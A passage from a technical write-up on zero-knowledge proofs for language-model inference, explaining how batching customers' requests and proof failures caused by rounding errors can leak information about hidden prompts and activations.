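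Sharing one proof among several customers is much more dangerous. Sable can prove several texts together, but the verifier then needs every prompt and answer and sees some activations from each text. *Sable* therefore warns against combining different customers' requests unless the only verifier is an auditor entitled to see them all.

### When a failed proof reveals something

A provider can leak information even when it sends no proof. If rounding errors push an honest run outside the permitted limits, the provider can't produce a proof for that answer. Whether this happens depends on the hidden activations, so the customer learns something about them from the failure.

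Suppose a customer wants to know which of two hidden prompts a provider uses. With the first prompt, proofs for a certain question fail about once in a million attempts, and with the second they never fail. Over a million attempts, the first prompt has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure, and a single failure would reveal that the provider uses it. Song concludes that any failure rate of this kind above zero breaks strict zero knowledge once an attacker sends enough requests.

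The practical harm depends on the secret. If one proof in a million fails, a million attempts can reveal at most about 21 bits. That would be enough to identify which of a few possible prompts was used, but far too little to recover a model with 400 billion 4-bit weights, which contains 1.6 trillion bits. An attacker who can find questions for which proofs fail more often can learn more, up to one bit per request when half the proofs fail.

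A failed proof could also reveal something about other customers' activity. Rounding can change with the requests that share a graphics card, so one customer's requests could push another's rounding errors past a fixed limit and make the proof fail.

The leak also affects systems that use whole numbers. In Sable, the integer model has no defined output if an intermediate value goes out of range, and the prover then stops. Anyone can confirm this for an open model by repeating the calculation, but with a closed model, the customer would learn something about hidden values from the failure.

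If a failed proof triggers an outage announcement, the announcement reveals the same information as the failure, so describing failed proofs as technical outages doesn't prevent the leak. Planned maintenance and shutdowns for faults that engineers find in separate tests are safe because they don't depend on anybody's request.

FlashProve-Next's rounding limits prevent these failures, even when a customer writes a prompt designed to cause them, as long as every kernel meets its stated error bound. If a kernel exceeds its bound, an honest provider's proof could fail and some of its secrets could leak. This wouldn't help a dishonest provider, because its proofs would still fail.
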